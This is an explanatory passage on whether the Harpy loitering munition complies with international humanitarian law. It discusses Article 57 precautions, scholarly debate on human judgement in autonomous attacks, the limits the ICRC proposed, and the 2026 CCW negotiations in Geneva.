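Under Article 57, an attack must be "cancelled or suspended if it becomes apparent" that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. The rule does not specify what happens if the attacker learns this but cannot stop the attack.

A Harpy crew has far longer than an artillery crew to learn of a reason to cancel an attack, although neither can recall its weapon after launch. Gunners do not break the law by failing to do the impossible, and one could argue that the Harpy crew's duty to cancel likewise ends at launch. But a shell lands within a minute or two, whereas over nine hours a Harpy crew may well learn that a relief agency has taken over the radar or that a ceasefire has begun.

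A better reading is that the inability to cancel counts against the decision to launch, because the commander chose this weapon and this patrol time, and Article 57 covers that choice. Schmitt and Thurnher lean towards this view in discussing weapons that are out of contact. They write that commanders should recognise that launch will probably be their last chance to exercise judgement, and that the longer a weapon flies after that, the less reasonable the decision to use it generally becomes. A long Harpy patrol would therefore need a stronger justification than a short one over the same ground.

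The crew also has some duties after launch. It can hold back the remaining munitions, and if it learns that civilians now run the radar, it can try to warn them to switch off the radar. That would be an unusual way to suspend an attack, but it may be the only one available.

### Must a person judge each attack?

Schmitt and Thurnher, of the US Naval War College, were replying to Human Rights Watch's 2012 report *Losing Humanity*, which called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. They accept that software cannot weigh military advantage against civilian lives. They argue that people still do this earlier, when they program the weapon and decide to launch it, and that the machine only applies the limits people have set.

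Their argument permits more than critics would like, but it sets a demanding standard for the commander, who must understand the judgements built into the weapon as well as its range and blast radius. By inference from this general test, a Harpy commander would need to know how wide the library's ranges are and who chose them, and knowing only that the munition "attacks air defence radars" would not be enough.

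Wood (2026), who studies military ethics at Hamburg University of Technology, goes further in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* and argues that the principle binds people, not weapons. In law, an attack is an act of violence, and only people act. Once launched, an autonomous weapon carries out a process, much as a shell follows its path, so any breach must lie in the decision to use it.

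Wood tests this on the example of an enemy command centre in a city, with up to ten civilians inside. A bomb would kill everyone in the building. A small armed drone would kill the soldiers and, because it sometimes mistakes a broom for a rifle, three to five of the civilians. He concludes that if the bomb would be lawful, the drone must be too, and that the attacker may even be obliged to use it because it kills fewer civilians.

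Wood does not mention the Harpy, but he says that anti-radiation missiles may home on civilian radar stations. He argues that operators must therefore know the civilian risks in the area, but that the missiles are not indiscriminate. The same reasoning would allow the desert launch and rule out many city launches. It could also favour the Harpy over a large bomb against a known radar near houses, since the Harpy's warhead is much smaller.

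Wood's example fits a search for unknown radars less well, because the commander in it has picked a building and knows roughly who is inside, while a Harpy crew may have picked only a large area and a list of signals. The comparison with a shell has the same weakness, because gunners choose roughly where their shell will land. Wood is right that responsibility stays with people, but that does not settle how much they must know about a target before attacking it.

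Critics who want a person to judge each attack think those who launch such a weapon must know more. Human Rights Watch argued that weighing proportionality takes human judgement that nobody could program into a robot. Schmitt and Thurnher also cite the legal scholars Jonathan Herbach and Markus Wagner. Herbach suggested that keeping humans in the loop might be the only way to follow the rules, and that autonomous weapons fail the duty of precaution because nobody can gauge their incidental harm beforehand. Wagner thought lawful uses would be so rare that the weapons would be useless.

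This view would forbid using the Harpy to search for radars that nobody has identified. It might allow a launch against one known battery, if a person had assessed that radar and its surroundings and if the munition could attack nothing else. Herbach's point about incidental harm applies well to the city launch but is much weaker in the desert, where a commander can make a good estimate because there is hardly anyone to harm. Schmitt and Thurnher would add that human judgement can also fail. In 1994 American pilots flew past two US Army helicopters, looked at them, mistook them for Iraqi ones and shot them down.

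The critics' rule goes further than current law, because Additional Protocol I does not require a person to approve each target separately, and a single attack can involve many shells and several objects. But Article 57 does require attackers to verify "the objectives to be attacked", which is hard to reconcile with a launch against any matching radar that appears. One decision can cover two batteries that a drone has just filmed, but it is much harder to argue that it covers every matching radar that might appear near a city in the next six hours.

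### The ICRC's proposed limits

In 2021 the ICRC, the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, called for new binding rules on autonomous weapons. The rules would ban weapons that are too unpredictable and those that target people. The ICRC proposed several limits on the rest but gave no numbers. These limits are the relevant ones for the Harpy because it targets equipment, even though an attack may kill a radar's crew.

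| Proposed limit | Does the Harpy meet it? |
|---|---|
| Target type: for example, only objects that are military by nature | Yes, if the library lists only radars such as missile fire-control radars; no, if it includes models that civilians also use |
| Area | Uncertain: the crew sets a search area, but the munition may attack beyond it |
| Duration | Possibly: the crew can plan a short patrol, but the full nine hours would be hard to defend |
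| Setting: for example, only where there are no civilians or civilian objects | Yes in an empty desert; no near a city |
| Supervision: people can monitor the weapon and switch it off in time | No, unless the munition has a data link |

The desert launch could meet the first four limits, depending on what the munition does at the boundary, but no choice of target or place would satisfy the last one. If states adopted the ICRC's proposals in full, owners of the standard Harpy would probably have to add a data link or stop using it.

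These are proposals, and a launch that breaks one of them may still be lawful today. They overlap with existing law because each would help a commander foresee what the weapon will hit.

### The Geneva talks in 2026

Governments have discussed such limits for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties. In 2023 they told a group of government experts to draft elements of a possible agreement. By September 2026 more than 70 states supported using the draft as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

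On 5 September, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, as Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported. The experts' approach probably covers the Harpy. Wood notes that their 2025 working definition included lethal systems even when they are used against equipment, and that it largely overlapped with his own, which includes anti-radiation missiles and many loitering munitions. But a definition alone doesn't restrict weapons, and an expert group's report does not bind governments. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the final report left out some of the progress made in the talks but was a sufficient foundation for negotiating a treaty.

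The decision fell to the convention's review conference in November. A group of 50 states led by Ireland wanted 25 days of negotiations in 2027, ending in a draft protocol. Russia, the United States and Israel, which makes the Harpy, were among the states opposing a timetable for binding rules, according to a Guardian report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026).

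The conference works by consensus, so any country can block a decision. Løvold (2026) describes how this shaped the outcome in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday 21 November, delegates were considering a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3:30 a.m., "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed. Løvold's newsletter belongs to a group that campaigns for a treaty, but ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) confirms that countries agreed to elaborate a possible accord by 2028 and made no commitment to binding rules.

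No text from Geneva therefore restricts the Harpy as of early December 2026. If the talks produce a protocol, it will bind only the states that accept it. Israel could stay out and keep making the Harpy, but a customer that joined might have to change how it uses its Harpys or give them up.
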